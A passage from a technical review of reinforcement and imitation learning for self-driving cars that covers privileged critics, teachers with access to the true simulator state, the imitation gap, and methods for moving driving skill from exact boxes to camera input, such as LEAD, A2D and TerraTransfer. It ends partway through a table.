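δ = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the current situation

If δ is positive, training makes the action more likely after that history. The policy gradient theorem, which underlies this update, requires the value V(h) of a history under the current policy. Estimating V(h) from images is hard because the critic first has to learn to interpret them. In a simulator, the developer can instead give the critic the exact state and train V(s), which is easier. This seems harmless because the developer discards the critic after training.

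V(s) can be wrong because the true state does not determine what the policy will do next. Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a van. In one drive, the camera recorded the pedestrian walking there three seconds ago, and the policy is about to brake. In another, the camera recorded nothing, and the policy is about to drive on. The true state is the same in both drives, so V(s) assigns them the same value, somewhere between the value of slowing down and the value of a collision. That estimate is too low for the first drive and too high for the second.

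A critic V(s) that sees only the true state discourages the car from gathering information. If the car slows down at a junction to get a better view, the delay lowers its reward. The better view adds to the car's observation history but doesn't change the true state, so it doesn't raise V(s).

Baisero and Amato prove the point in general. They take two histories that imply the same probabilities for every state but after which the policy acts differently. Averaging V(s) over those probabilities gives the same result for both histories, but their true values differ, so the average must be wrong for at least one of them. They also show that V(s) is usually not well defined for a policy with memory. The chance that the policy brakes in state s depends on which histories led there and how long they were, and s does not contain that information. The critic's target therefore keeps changing with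 the latest training data.

The exception is that V(s) is unbiased if every observation reveals the whole state and the policy reacts only to the latest observation. Pinto and colleagues, who introduced the state-based critic for robots, tested it under almost these conditions, with camera images that showed the entire workspace. Their good results are therefore weak evidence that it would work on a street where parked vans block the view.

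How much harm the bias does also depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. Subtracting V(s) from the rewards the agent collected introduces no bias, because once the history is fixed, the policy's choice of action doesn't depend on s. The bias enters when the critic's estimate replaces future rewards. PPO usually blends collected rewards with estimates. With the settings in *DriveZero*, a reward that arrives two seconds after an action is weighted at 54% of its full value when judging that action, compared with 90% if the algorithm used no estimates. A state-only critic would therefore most distort the credit for actions whose rewards arrive later than that.

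### Giving the critic both the history and the state

The remedy is a critic V(h, s) that receives the policy's history and the true state together. The history determines how the policy will behave, and the state determines how the world will. Averaged over the states that fit a history, this critic gives the correct value:

V(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) V(h, s)

The same holds for the values of single actions, so the policy gradient is unbiased.

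In the detector example, suppose a half-trained policy slows down in one in ten of the encounters where the detector has reported nobody. If a pedestrian is there, V(h, s) predicts a cost of 90.1, and slowing down is 89.1 better than predicted. If nobody is there, it predicts 0.1, and slowing down is 0.9 worse. Weighting these differences by the probabilities of the two cases, 2.2% and 97.8%, gives slowing down an average advantage of 1.10. A critic that receives only the history predicts a cost of 2.10, and slowing down is again 1.10 better. So although the privileged critic receives the true state in each encounter, on average it does not train the policy to act on information the policy lacks.

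Unbiased updates can still be noisy. In this example, at this stage, a single update varies about seven times as much with V(h, s) as with V(h). Once the policy slows down every other time, it varies only half as much. Baisero and Amato expect the noise from the state to be fairly low in practice, because an agent that has learned its task has usually gathered enough information to be nearly certain of the state. This argument is weaker for driving, where a good policy passes many vans without ever finding out what was behind them.

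The experiments compared the critics on eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 training runs each. In the two "Heaven-Hell" tasks, the agent has to choose the right branch of a fork and can learn which one it is only by first visiting a priest elsewhere. Only the agents with V(h, s) solved either version. V(s) gave the same estimate at the fork whether or not the agent had seen the priest, while V(h, s) learned to give a higher one after the visit. V(s) did as well as the best method in only one of the eight tasks, and in a cleaning task its performance collapsed partway through training. None of the tasks involves driving, but a car that has to edge forward at the junction to see must also act to get information before deciding.

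A developer can build a V(s) critic by accident. This happens if they prepare a system like DriveRL for the road by adding missed detections and position errors to the policy's boxes but still give the critic only the clean ones. The critic then no longer receives the policy's history, so it needs both the noisy and the clean boxes.

### Does a privileged critic make learning faster?

An unbiased critic leads to the same best policy as an ordinary one, so it can only help by making training faster or more reliable. Baisero and Amato could only conjecture how it does this. They argue that the true state gives the policy gradient no information that V(h) lacks, but helps as a ready-made summary of a complicated history. In theory, any other state drawn at random from the belief would work as well.

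*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a more precise explanation. Real policies keep a compressed memory, such as the last few frames, rather than their whole history. Two different histories can produce the same memory, which is called *aliasing*. If a policy's memory covers 0.8 seconds, it is the same whether a pedestrian walked behind the van two seconds ago or nobody is there.

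Lambrechts and colleagues derived upper limits on the critic's error after a given amount of training. An ordinary critic's limit includes error from four sources: limited data, the critic's simple form, a mismatch between the situations it samples and those it predicts from, and aliasing. The aliasing error grows with the difference between the probabilities implied by the full history and those implied by the memory, and it is zero for a critic that receives both the memory and the state. A similar term disappears from the limit on the policy's shortfall.

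A privileged critic can also make the policy update less accurate. The algorithm has to fit the update to the critic's judgements using only the policy's memory, and judgements that depend on a hidden state can be harder to fit. According to the paper, this error may be larger than with an ordinary critic. The proof also assumes a memory with fixed rules and a critic that is a weighted sum of given features, and both assumptions exclude the networks that drive cars. It explains why a privileged critic can help but doesn't predict by how much. A privileged critic also doesn't improve the policy's memory, so a car that has forgotten the pedestrian can still only treat all vans with the same caution.

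*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable result for the standard method. It considers problems in which different probabilities over the states always lead to measurably different probabilities over the observations. The strength of this link runs from 0 to 1, and for the detector above it is 0.78, the 80% hit rate minus the 2% false-alarm rate. Even in such problems, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, training with V(h, s) can require a number of episodes that grows faster than any power of the problem's size. This is because the algorithm does little computation per episode, so a problem that needs a lot of computation also needs many episodes.

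Their alternative does more work with each batch of experience. It learns an approximate belief b(z) from the simulator's states, where z is a short window of recent observations and actions. It then updates the policy with an average over the states that may be present:

new π(a | z) ∝ old π(a | z) × exp(η × average of Q(z, s, a) over s drawn from b(z))

Here π(a | z) is the probability of taking action a, Q(z, s, a) is the critic's value for that action, and η is the step size. The averaging removes the noise that comes from training on one hidden state at a time. The number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially with the problem's size, though computing time grows somewhat faster. These are worst-case guarantees for problems with finitely many states and observations, and Cai and colleagues do not claim that ordinary driving simulations are as hard as the worst case.

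### A critic does not need the whole state

In a large simulation, most of the true state is irrelevant to the next few seconds. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, proved that the critic can receive any signal that depends on the state, alongside the history, without biasing the policy gradient. The signal could be only the positions of hidden pedestrians, or even the action that an expert with full information would take. Using the expert's action this way lets a developer benefit from an expert without making the policy imitate it. The signal must not contain information about the action the policy is about to choose.

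All such signals are permissible, so the developer has to find out which are useful. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests. The first can be run before training, on drives recorded with any policy, including a random one. A program predicts both the signal and the later reward from the history and the action, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal carries information about future reward that the history lacks. The second test trains one critic with the signal and another without it, then compares their prediction errors.

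On twelve benchmark tasks, critics with a well-chosen partial signal often matched or beat critics with the full state. The partial-signal critics beat both kinds of full-state critic in two memory tasks, but the full-state critic V(h, s) did slightly better in the smaller Heaven-Hell task. In one task an ordinary critic was best, so privileged information doesn't always help.

A smaller experiment shows the effect more directly, but also shows that it can be weak. The state had five components. The policy observed two, and the reward depended almost entirely on two others. Total return during training was about 123,000 when exactly those two were added to the critic's input, 119,000 when the critic received the full state, and 106,000 with no privileged signal. The standard deviation across ten runs was around 18,000 for the two privileged critics, so the experiment can't establish that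 leaving out the irrelevant component helped, though it suggests that this did no harm. For a driving critic, hidden road users near the planned path are the obvious signal to try first, but these tasks were far simpler than traffic.

### Using the reward and the critic while driving

DriveRL's optional search, which tries out candidate actions in a short simulation, puts both back to work after training. *DriveZero* gives each candidate the score

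S = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V

where the r's are the training rewards over the next five steps, V is the critic's estimate for the situation after them, and γ is 0.99. If a serious event ends the simulated drive, the later terms drop out. Candidates differ in their first action only, and from then on the policy continues in its usual way. The five steps cover one second. Other road users keep their current acceleration and rate of turn, within limits, and do not react to the car.

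A candidate action replaces the policy's usual action only if its estimated value is at least 0.03 higher, which is about the reward the policy gets in three flawless steps. This margin guards against small errors in the critic and in the predicted movements. The search raised the average nuPlan score by little more than 0.1 with 8 or 16 candidates, by 0.39 with 32, and by 0.56 with 64.

Almost 90% of that gain came from the three tests in which other traffic moves as recorded. In the three tests with reactive traffic, the average gain was only 0.12, and one score fell slightly. This is probably because the search also assumes that traffic ignores the car, which is true only in the first kind of test. Real drivers react, so the smaller figure is probably a better estimate of the gain in real driving, even before accounting for perception error.

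All six tests supplied labelled boxes. With detected boxes, an error in one box can outweigh the 0.03 safety margin many times over, because a new collision carries a penalty of 1. Trying more candidates does not average out such errors, because the search scores every candidate against the same boxes. If a pedestrian's box is half a metre to the side, the search may select a candidate that passes through the pedestrian's real position.

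The search can also undo caution that the policy has learned. Suppose a policy has trained on realistic detections with exact penalties and now slows down near vans. In the simulated second, no box appears from behind the van, so a faster candidate incurs no collision penalty. The critic then determines whether the search replaces the cautious action. If the critic trained on the same realistic detections, its estimate includes the average penalty for driving fast near vans, which counts against the faster candidate. If it trained on exact boxes, its estimate includes no such penalty when no pedestrian is visible, and the search may choose the faster candidate.

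The critic V(h, s) is sound for training, but it cannot run in the car because it needs the true state as input. A developer who wants both a privileged critic and a search in the car has to train a second critic on the policy's own input.

The reward inside the search needs a similar correction. The software could score each candidate in several possible scenes, some with a pedestrian behind the van, instead of only in the scene the detector reports, and weight each score by that scene's probability. In the detector example, driving on after a report of "nobody" would then have a penalty of 2.2 instead of 0, so the software would choose to slow down, which has a penalty of 1. DriveRL already simulates its candidates in one parallel batch, so adding scenes would mostly take more computing power. Estimating how often someone is standing behind a van would be harder.

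## Limiting what a privileged teacher may react to

A collision penalty depends on the policy's own actions, so a policy can learn from it to be cautious around vans, even when no camera could have detected the pedestrian behind one. A teacher's label instead records the teacher's action, and a teacher that receives the true state may have braked for someone who isn't visible in the student's image. From such images, the student can learn only how often the teacher brakes.

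### Slowing for one van in twenty

Suppose a car passes a parked van, and in 5% of cases a pedestrian behind it is about to step out. The penalty is 1 for slowing down and 100 for a collision. As before, if a pedestrian is there, slowing down always prevents a collision and driving on always causes one. The student's camera image is the same whether or not a pedestrian is there.

A teacher with the true state slows down only when there is a pedestrian, at an average cost of 0.05 per van.

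The student trains on images paired with the teacher's actions. If it outputs a probability q of slowing down, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, averages

L(q) = −0.05 ln q − 0.95 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.05. The student therefore slows down at random for one van in twenty, whether or not anyone is there. In 95% of the encounters with a pedestrian, it drives on:

cost = 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.8

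The penalty would be 1 for always slowing down and 5 for never slowing down. The student has copied a nearly perfect driver as closely as its images allow, but it is hardly safer than a car that ignores vans.

Other kinds of student do no better. If the software always takes the student's most probable action, the student never slows down. A student that outputs a speed and trains on squared error learns the teacher's average speed. If the teacher passes empty vans at 50 km/h and the others at 20 km/h, this student passes every van at 48.5 km/h.

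More recordings don't help, because the teacher still slows down for the same fraction of vans. DAgger doesn't help either, because the teacher's labels for the student's own drives also depend on the hidden pedestrian. The loss doesn't include the collision penalty, so the student would slow down for one van in twenty even if the penalty were 10,000.

A teacher that had only the student's view and chose the lowest-cost action would slow down for every van. Its own cost would rise from 0.05 to 1, but the student could now copy it exactly, so the student's cost would fall from 4.8 to 1. This works because the teacher chooses actions by their cost. If the developer hid the pedestrian from a hand-written teacher whose only rule is to brake for pedestrians, that teacher would never slow down, and the student's cost would rise to 5. To avoid this, the developer would also have to write a rule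 for vans.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, named the difference between the teacher's policy and the one its student learns the *imitation gap*. They proved that a student with enough data and a flexible enough network learns, for each observation o,

student(o) = average of teacher(s) over the states s that produce o

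where each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs in training. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, derived a closely related result in the same year. A later paper, *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), uses the word "inimitable" for a teacher whose student can learn only such an average.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the gap with four doors. The first opens only with a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and the others give −2, and the best door changes each time. A teacher that receives the location of the best door opens it at once. Without that information, its student picks one of the three at random and earns −2/3 on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code. Developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, but here that works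 less well than reinforcement learning alone, because the student would have to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance.

The same team used teachers with different viewing ranges to train students in a grid world, where the agent has to find a goal in one of the corners. Students learned better policies from teachers whose range was closest to their own. This is direct evidence for limiting the teacher, though the task is far simpler than driving.

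The gap between student and teacher is small when the student's observations nearly always reveal the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) measures the uncertainty at each step as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a student that averages its teacher's actions in this way falls short of the teacher by at most twice the sum of this uncertainty over all steps.

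For the van, the uncertainty is 0.05, so the limit is 0.1, or 10 on the example's cost scale. The actual shortfall is 4.75, so the student meets the guarantee, yet its cost is still almost five times that of a car that always slows down. Low average uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a driving student is safe, because the rare state may be the one with the pedestrian.

### LEAD's changes to a rule-based teacher

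*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR in June 2026) tested how much a teacher's privileges matter for a full driving system in CARLA. Its teacher builds on PDM-Lite, a hand-written driver that reads the simulator's true state. PDM-Lite searches the lane map for a route, shifts the path around obstacles, and sets a speed from the speed limit, a car-following rule and predicted overlaps between bounding boxes. The student, TransFuser v5 (TFv5), drives on camera images and lidar.

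The team describes three mismatches between teacher and student. *Visibility asymmetry* means that the teacher reacts to things the student's sensors cannot pick up, such as a pedestrian behind a van. *Uncertainty asymmetry* means that the teacher knows exact speeds and accelerations, so it can drive safely with very small margins. A student that copies those margins but has only rough estimates of these values will sometimes hit something. *Intent asymmetry* means that the teacher follows a dense line of points along the route, while the student receives a single target point ahead.

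To reduce the first two, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the part of PDM-Lite that sets the speed. They call the new teacher LEAD. The table draws on the main paper and *Supplementary Material for LEAD*.

| Situation | PDM-Lite | LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Road users outside the camera view | reacts to them | ignores them |
| Pedestrians | brakes if predicted boxes overlap, often late | stops once enough pixels of a moving pedestrian are visible |
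| Other hazards nearby | brakes if it predicts a collision | also brakes for visible hazards close to the car |
| Traffic lights | may stop too close to the line to keep the light in view | reacts only to lights in the camera view and stops farther back |
| Speed limit | uses the posted limit | uses the posted limit or the second-highest speed among nearby vehicles, whichever is lower |
| Rain, fog, darkness | keeps the same target speed | slows down |
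| Junctions with a blocked view, streets lined with parked cars | has no special rule | slows down in advance |
| Turns across oncoming traffic | relies on exact boxes and motion | doubles the length, width and height of conflicting vehicles' boxes |
| Emergency vehicles | slows slightly until they pass | stops fully once they are visible enough to camera or radar |

To decide whether a junction has a blocked view, the teacher computes a score for each camera from the points of the scene that the camera covers:

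s = (q / d_max) × (share of points that pass a filter)

Here the filter selects points by height, distance and object type, q is close to the largest distance among the points that pass the filter, and d_max is the maximum distance. A low score means the view is blocked.

The visibility rules lower the target speed by at most 1.75 metres per second in total. With the full reduction on a 30 km/h street, the teacher still reaches 23.7 km/h, but its braking distance shrinks by almost 40%.

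In the van example, the pixel rule stops the teacher from braking for a pedestrian whom the student cannot detect, and the rules for blocked views replace that braking with caution that the student can learn from its images. These rules may not cover every case, because the rule for narrow streets responds to a concentration of parked vehicles, and a single van on an open street might not trigger it.

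### The same student with a different teacher

Nguyen and colleagues used the new teacher to record a dataset that matched the old one in size and in the places it covered. They trained TFv5 on each dataset and tested it on two sets of CARLA routes, Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 kilometres) and Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 metres). With the new dataset, the average driving score over three training runs rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The standard deviation for the old teacher on Longest6 v2 was 4.4, so the gain there is well outside the usual variation.

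The teacher's own driving score hardly changed. PDM-Lite and LEAD both score 73 on Longest6 v2, and they score 97.0 and 96.8 on Bench2Drive. A developer choosing between them by these scores would have had no reason to prefer LEAD.

The gain is much larger on the long routes, probably because the tests use the older leaderboard formula, which multiplies the score by a separate penalty factor for every infraction. A student that makes slightly fewer mistakes per kilometre gains little on a 150-metre route, where it often makes none, but gains more over 2 kilometres because the penalties accumulate.

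The experiment shows that changing the teacher helped, but not that better alignment with the sensors was the whole reason. The supplement lists other differences between the teachers that have little to do with visibility. LEAD keeps 6 metres from cyclists where PDM-Lite kept 1, and it overtakes at 40 km/h instead of 50. Its top speed in urban junctions is 25 km/h, down from 64, whereas the visibility rules reduce speed by only 1.75 metres per second (6.3 km/h). Some of the student's gain may come from copying a slower driver.

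LEAD also completes 96.6% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite, so it is the better driver by this measure. The ablations add all the changes to the teacher at once, so they don't show how much each rule contributed. A useful further test would be to slow PDM-Lite by the same amount everywhere, regardless of what the cameras can capture, and train the same student on its driving.

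### Gains from navigation, sensors and data

The final student, TFv6, scores about 95 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2. Most of that improvement did not come from the teacher. The table shows the results as changes are added one at a time.

| Configuration | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5 with PDM-Lite as teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| LEAD as teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Late processing of the target point removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
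| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Radar added | 42.6 | 90.0 |
| Larger and more varied dataset, smaller image network | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| Steering and speed controller tuned | 57.7 | 94.7 |
| Larger image network (TFv6) | 62.9 | 95.3 |

The new teacher accounts for 29% of the total gain on Longest6 v2 and 12% on Bench2Drive. These shares could have been different if the team had made the changes in another order.

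The third and fourth rows address intent asymmetry. TFv5 made two kinds of mistake even in clear weather and light traffic. When the target point was far away, or behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent. When the point was in the next lane, the car steered straight for it regardless of the traffic.

Nguyen and colleagues traced both partly to a small network layer that added the target point only after the student had processed the scene. They removed the layer, fed the point in alongside the scene, and gave the student the previous, current and next target points so it could tell where the route was heading. As a side effect, the car strayed from the route more often, because it steered back towards the next point less sharply.

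The team closed the intent gap by giving the student more information and left the teacher's route unchanged. This is safe as long as the car will have the same information, and a navigation system can supply three points as easily as one. Extra sensors also give the student more information. In a version with all-round cameras and the smaller image network, the Longest6 v2 score rose from 43 with cameras alone to 52 with either lidar or radar, and to 54 with both.

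Training on LEAD data also improved results on benchmarks made from real recordings, for example raising PDMS on NAVSIM from 85.4 to 86.4. For these tests, Nguyen and colleagues used only CARLA's labels for objects and road layout, leaving out the teacher's driving because its style differs from that of human drivers. The result therefore supports using simulated images to train perception, but it is not evidence about whether a limited teacher produces safer driving on real roads.

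### How far the student still trails the teacher

TFv6 completes 86.8% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, almost ten percentage points below LEAD. Its driving score is within two points of the teacher's because a mistake near the end of a short route lowers the score only slightly.

The gap is far wider in Town13, a CARLA town held out of training. Its 20 test routes average 12.4 kilometres, with around 100 traffic scenarios each. The score here is route completion multiplied by an infraction factor that accounts for distance. TFv6 scored 4.04, about twice TFv5's 2.12, while the privileged PDM-Lite planner scored 58.5. TFv6 completed less of each route than TFv5, 40% against 50%, but committed fewer infractions for the distance it drove.

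Unfamiliar streets explain only part of the gap to PDM-Lite. A version of TFv6 trained on Town13 scored 14.65, which closes about a fifth of that gap.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between student and teacher to imitation itself. A student that copies recorded drives makes small errors that take it to positions the teacher never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes larger errors. The team had already tried to counter this by recording images from cameras shifted sideways and turned by up to 15 degrees, and pairing them with the path the teacher actually drove. The project page for *LEAD* shows that the teacher, with less information, sometimes pulls into a gap that is too small and has to recover, so the student also gets examples of recovering.

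The explanation is plausible for a 12-kilometre route, but no experiment in *LEAD* separates imitation errors from the effects of poor perception or of the teacher's remaining privileges. *LEAD* suggests DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step. DAgger would address the drift but not the van problem, so the teacher would still need limits on what it may react to.

Nguyen and colleagues say that their hand-written limits needed tuning specific to driving, and that they don't know whether the approach carries over to learned teachers or human demonstrations. Computing what the cameras can pick up raises the time per recorded frame from 124 to 182 milliseconds.

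### Training teacher and student together

The alternative to writing limits by hand is to let the student's results change the teacher. The van example shows why this can work. Suppose the teacher slows down for every pedestrian and also for some of the empty vans, so that it slows for a share q of all vans. The student copies that share. It pays 1 when it slows down and an average of 5 when it drives on:

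student's cost = q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

The original teacher has q = 0.05, which gives 4.8. Each additional van the teacher slows down for raises the teacher's own cost but lowers the student's, so the student's cost is lowest at q = 1. A developer who trains the teacher to minimise the student's cost therefore gets the cautious teacher without writing a rule for vans.

Warrington and colleagues' method, A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger), applies this principle by repeating three steps. First, the student drives in the simulator, though early in training the teacher sometimes takes control. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the teacher so that the student would earn more reward by copying it. Finally, the student trains on the adjusted teacher's actions.

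A2D was tested on a grid that represents a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice at a random position. Each move gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 20 and stepping on the weak ice gives −100. A teacher that receives the position of the weak patch crosses the lake safely. Its student, whose image doesn't show the patch, also crosses the lake and gets an average total reward of −26.6. A2D learned to walk around the lake instead, which gives a total reward of 4.

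The team also built a version of the van scene in CARLA, in which a child may run out from behind a parked truck. The student received greyscale images from a front camera, and the teacher received six numbers that described the whole scene. A student that imitated a fixed teacher learned quickly but often hit the child. A student trained with A2D took longer to learn, but it avoided the collisions and earned more reward. Reinforcement learning from the images alone gave poor and erratic results in the same number of steps, about 400,000.

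This experiment is the closest to the problem in this section, but it covers a single scenario, and the child was present in half of the trials. If the child appeared in only 5% of them, the same number of trials would include a tenth as many with a child, so learning would probably take much longer.

A2D also needs a teacher that gradient-based training can adjust, which in practice means a neural network. PDM-Lite is a set of rules, so A2D cannot adjust it. The student also has to drive in a simulator that renders images throughout training, so A2D loses much of the speed that makes privileged teachers attractive. For these reasons, Nguyen and colleagues judged joint training often impractical in large driving simulations.

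Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, avoid most of the rendering. They deduct a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever its action differs from what the student would do. To estimate the student's action, they train a third network that predicts it from the teacher's own input, so they need to render images for only some of the situations. The penalty follows from a known limit on how much worse than its teacher a student can be:

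teacher's return − student's return ≤ 2√2 × r_max × √ε / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and ε is the average difference between their actions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the last term multiplies the rest by 10,000, so the limit is useful as a reason to reduce ε but not as a prediction.

In the main test, a simulated drone had to fly past pillars. The teacher received the distance to each pillar, while the student received images from a camera with a limited field of view. Every teacher succeeded in more than 98% of flights. Students that copied a fixed teacher succeeded in 5% of flights when trained on recorded data and 8% when trained with DAgger, compared with 46% for the full method. In the full method, the teacher had learned to turn the drone so that its camera faced the direction of flight. A driving teacher trained this way might learn to edge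 forward at a junction where the view is blocked.

Much of this gain comes from the teacher and student sharing the final layer of their networks. A version with the shared layer but without the influence on the teacher reached 38%. The full method's extra 8 points are uncertain, because each version had three training runs and the shared-layer version had a standard deviation of 11 points.

The penalty also measures how much the teacher and student disagree, rather than how much harm the disagreement causes. In the van example, the average disagreement between the all-seeing teacher and its student is only 0.2 on the method's scale, because they act alike at most vans. Training would favor a teacher that always slows down over the all-seeing one only if the developer multiplied the penalty by at least 4.8. A2D needs no such weight because it trains the teacher on the student's reward.

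If the teacher has to stay as it is, the student can ignore some of its labels. Weihs and colleagues proposed this in a method called ADVISOR, which mixes two training signals:

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement learning loss

A separate network predicts the teacher's action from the student's observation. The weight w is close to 1 where these predictions are accurate, so the student imitates the teacher, and close to 0 where they are not, so the student learns from reward. The method beat pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed mixtures of the two on a range of navigation and coordination tasks.

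Rare hazards could be a problem for this method. When nobody is behind the van, the prediction "95% drive on" is nearly right, so the student keeps imitating the teacher's full speed. It learns from reward only in the 5% of encounters where a pedestrian is there. Weihs and colleagues mention a variant that uses the largest error among all states with the same observation, which would suit this case better but is harder to compute. With either version, the student still needs reinforcement learning from images, which the teacher was supposed to make unnecessary.

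It takes much less work to add random disturbances to the teacher's movements while it trains. Song and colleagues tried this with simulated walking robots and found that students could learn better from a teacher trained with extra motor noise than from one trained for the exact test conditions. They link this to smoother behaviour, which is easier to copy from imprecise observations. In a car, such noise might discourage the late braking and narrow margins that LEAD's uncertainty rules address. It would probably not help with the pedestrian behind the van, because the teacher would still receive that pedestrian's position.

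Developers who train their own teacher by reinforcement learning can instead remove hidden road users from its input before training begins, while keeping them in the simulation and in the collision penalty. The teacher then has to learn when to slow down near vans, and it can still train on boxes at the speed of a vectorised simulator. Neither DriveRL nor OPTED's teacher is trained this way, and the inputs to both can include hidden pedestrians.

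## Moving the driving skill from true state to sensors

A teacher that learned from boxes and maps cannot drive on camera images, even if its developer limited what it may react to. Developers have tried four ways to transfer its skill: predicting the boxes and maps from sensor data and feeding them to the teacher, training a student on recorded images with the teacher's labels, letting the student drive while the teacher labels the situations it reaches, and training a camera-based world model to match a privileged one. Some students come close to their teacher's benchmark score, but the benchmarks hardly test behaviour around hidden pedestrians.

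### Predicting the teacher's inputs

The most direct method leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds perception software that reproduces its inputs. Two papers from 2023 apply this to Roach, a policy that learned to drive in CARLA by reinforcement learning. Roach's input is a stack of 15 masks, which are black-and-white maps of a square 38.4 metres wide around the car. The road, the lane lines and the exact route to follow have one mask each, while vehicles, pedestrians and "stop zones", where a traffic light or stop sign forbids driving, have four each, taken at successive moments.

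In *Privileged to Predicted*, Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) replaced the exact masks with predicted ones, one kind at a time. They trained a network on 20 hours of CARLA driving to predict the masks from three cameras. The loss was binary cross-entropy, which treats each cell of a mask as a separate yes-or-no question. Because few cells contain a pedestrian, they weighted each of those cells 15 times as heavily as an empty one.

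The usual measure for such masks is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true masks overlap divided by the area either covers. The network reached 0.788 for roads, 0.403 for vehicles, 0.132 for lane lines and 0.013 for pedestrians. A second network that predicted only roads and lane lines reached 0.924 and 0.756. The team therefore kept the exact masks for vehicles and pedestrians in every driving test.

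| Change to Roach's input | Driving score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.778 |
| Roads and lane lines predicted | 0.729 |
| Roads and lane lines removed | 0.868 |
| Route predicted | 0.484 |
| Route replaced by a blurred spot at the next target point | 0.018 |
| Stop zones replaced by an exact yes-or-no signal for red lights | 0.747 |
| The same signal predicted from the front camera | 0.659 |

Errors in the predicted roads hardly affected Roach, even without retraining (second row), because it was following the exact route and mostly ignoring the road masks. An agent trained with no roads or lane lines did at least as well. Scores varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.2, and the predicted route had only one run, so only the largest drops are reliable.

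Özsüer and colleagues also found that the perception network had good IoU on recorded data but made much worse predictions early in the agent's reinforcement learning. The network had learned from CARLA's autopilot, which drives sensibly, while an agent in early training reaches places the autopilot never visits.

*DriveAdapter* (Jia, Gao et al., 2023) replaced all the exact perception masks with predicted ones at once. The network that predicted them used four cameras and lidar and reached an average IoU of 0.35 in unfamiliar scenes. On long routes in one CARLA town, the unchanged Roach expert policy scored 8.9 with predicted masks and 74.2 with exact ones. Two students that had learned to drive from sensors by imitation scored 31.0 and 46.5 on the same routes, so keeping the expert policy was worse than training a new one.

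Jia and colleagues attribute this drop to both perception errors and Roach's own mistakes, but Roach's mistakes cannot explain it, because the same policy made them when it scored 74.2. The larger problem is that predicted masks have a different distribution from exact ones. Vehicles were blurred or incomplete, and traffic lights were sometimes wrong. Roach had trained only on sharp, correct masks, so its training did not determine how it would respond to flawed ones.

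Their remedy was to insert small trainable networks, called adapters, between Roach's layers. Each adapter trains with the loss

loss at layer i = distance(adapted feature, feature computed from the exact masks)

A feature here is a layer's internal numerical description of the scene. The adapters also receive features straight from the sensors, so they can restore information that the predicted masks lost. Where hand-written safety rules overrode Roach, the team dropped this loss and trained the adapters to produce the corrected action. The system achieved the best results at the time on two CARLA benchmarks.

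*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the predicted boxes. Its teacher accepts any number of road users but compresses them into 64 numbers, each a maximum over all the road users. Many different sets of boxes produce the same 64 numbers, since a distant car, for instance, may not determine any of the maxima. Recovering every box is therefore a harder problem than driving requires, and a network can instead predict the 64 numbers directly from the image.

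This is a good argument about how much accuracy the policy needs, but the paper does not compare TerraTransfer with a version that predicts boxes, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Boxes also let an engineer check, after a near miss, whether the pedestrian's box was missing or the policy failed to react to it. And the 2023 results apply to a policy trained only on perfect inputs, while DriveRL, which drives Xiaomi's test cars on detected boxes, had some flawed inputs in its training.

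### Training a student on recorded frames

TerraTransfer's teacher learned by self-play over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in TerraZero. The student keeps the part of the teacher that processes the car's own motion and the final layers, which choose among 12 actions. It replaces the parts that process roads and other road users with a pretrained image network and two small trainable layers.

The training data are 1.83 million frames from nuPlan, or about 51 hours. Each frame pairs an image with the boxes and map for the same moment. The teacher receives the boxes and map, the student receives the image, and the student's trainable layers minimise

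L = KL(teacher's action probabilities ‖ student's action probabilities) + 0.5 × structural loss

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities to the actions, and it grows when the student assigns a low probability to an action the teacher favours. The structural loss compares the scenes in a training batch. If two scenes have similar features in the teacher, they should also have similar features in the student. The comparison uses only the main directions in which the teacher's features vary, 9 for roads and 13 for road users.

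The human driver's recorded actions play no part in the training. The teacher can label any situation, however the car got there. In one test, the student trained on frames gathered by a car that took random actions, and its score was broadly similar. But those frames came from HUGSIM, which was also the test simulator, and that may have helped.

Both parts of the loss were necessary. The student scored 0.319 on HUGSIM with the action loss alone, 0.307 with the structural loss alone, and 0.490 with both. The student trained on the action loss alone matched its teacher's actions more closely than the student trained on both, with a remaining action loss of 0.0062 against 0.0312, but it drove far worse. A low imitation loss is therefore weak evidence that the driving skill has transferred.

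| HUGSIM tier | Scenarios | Teacher, exact state | Student, cameras |
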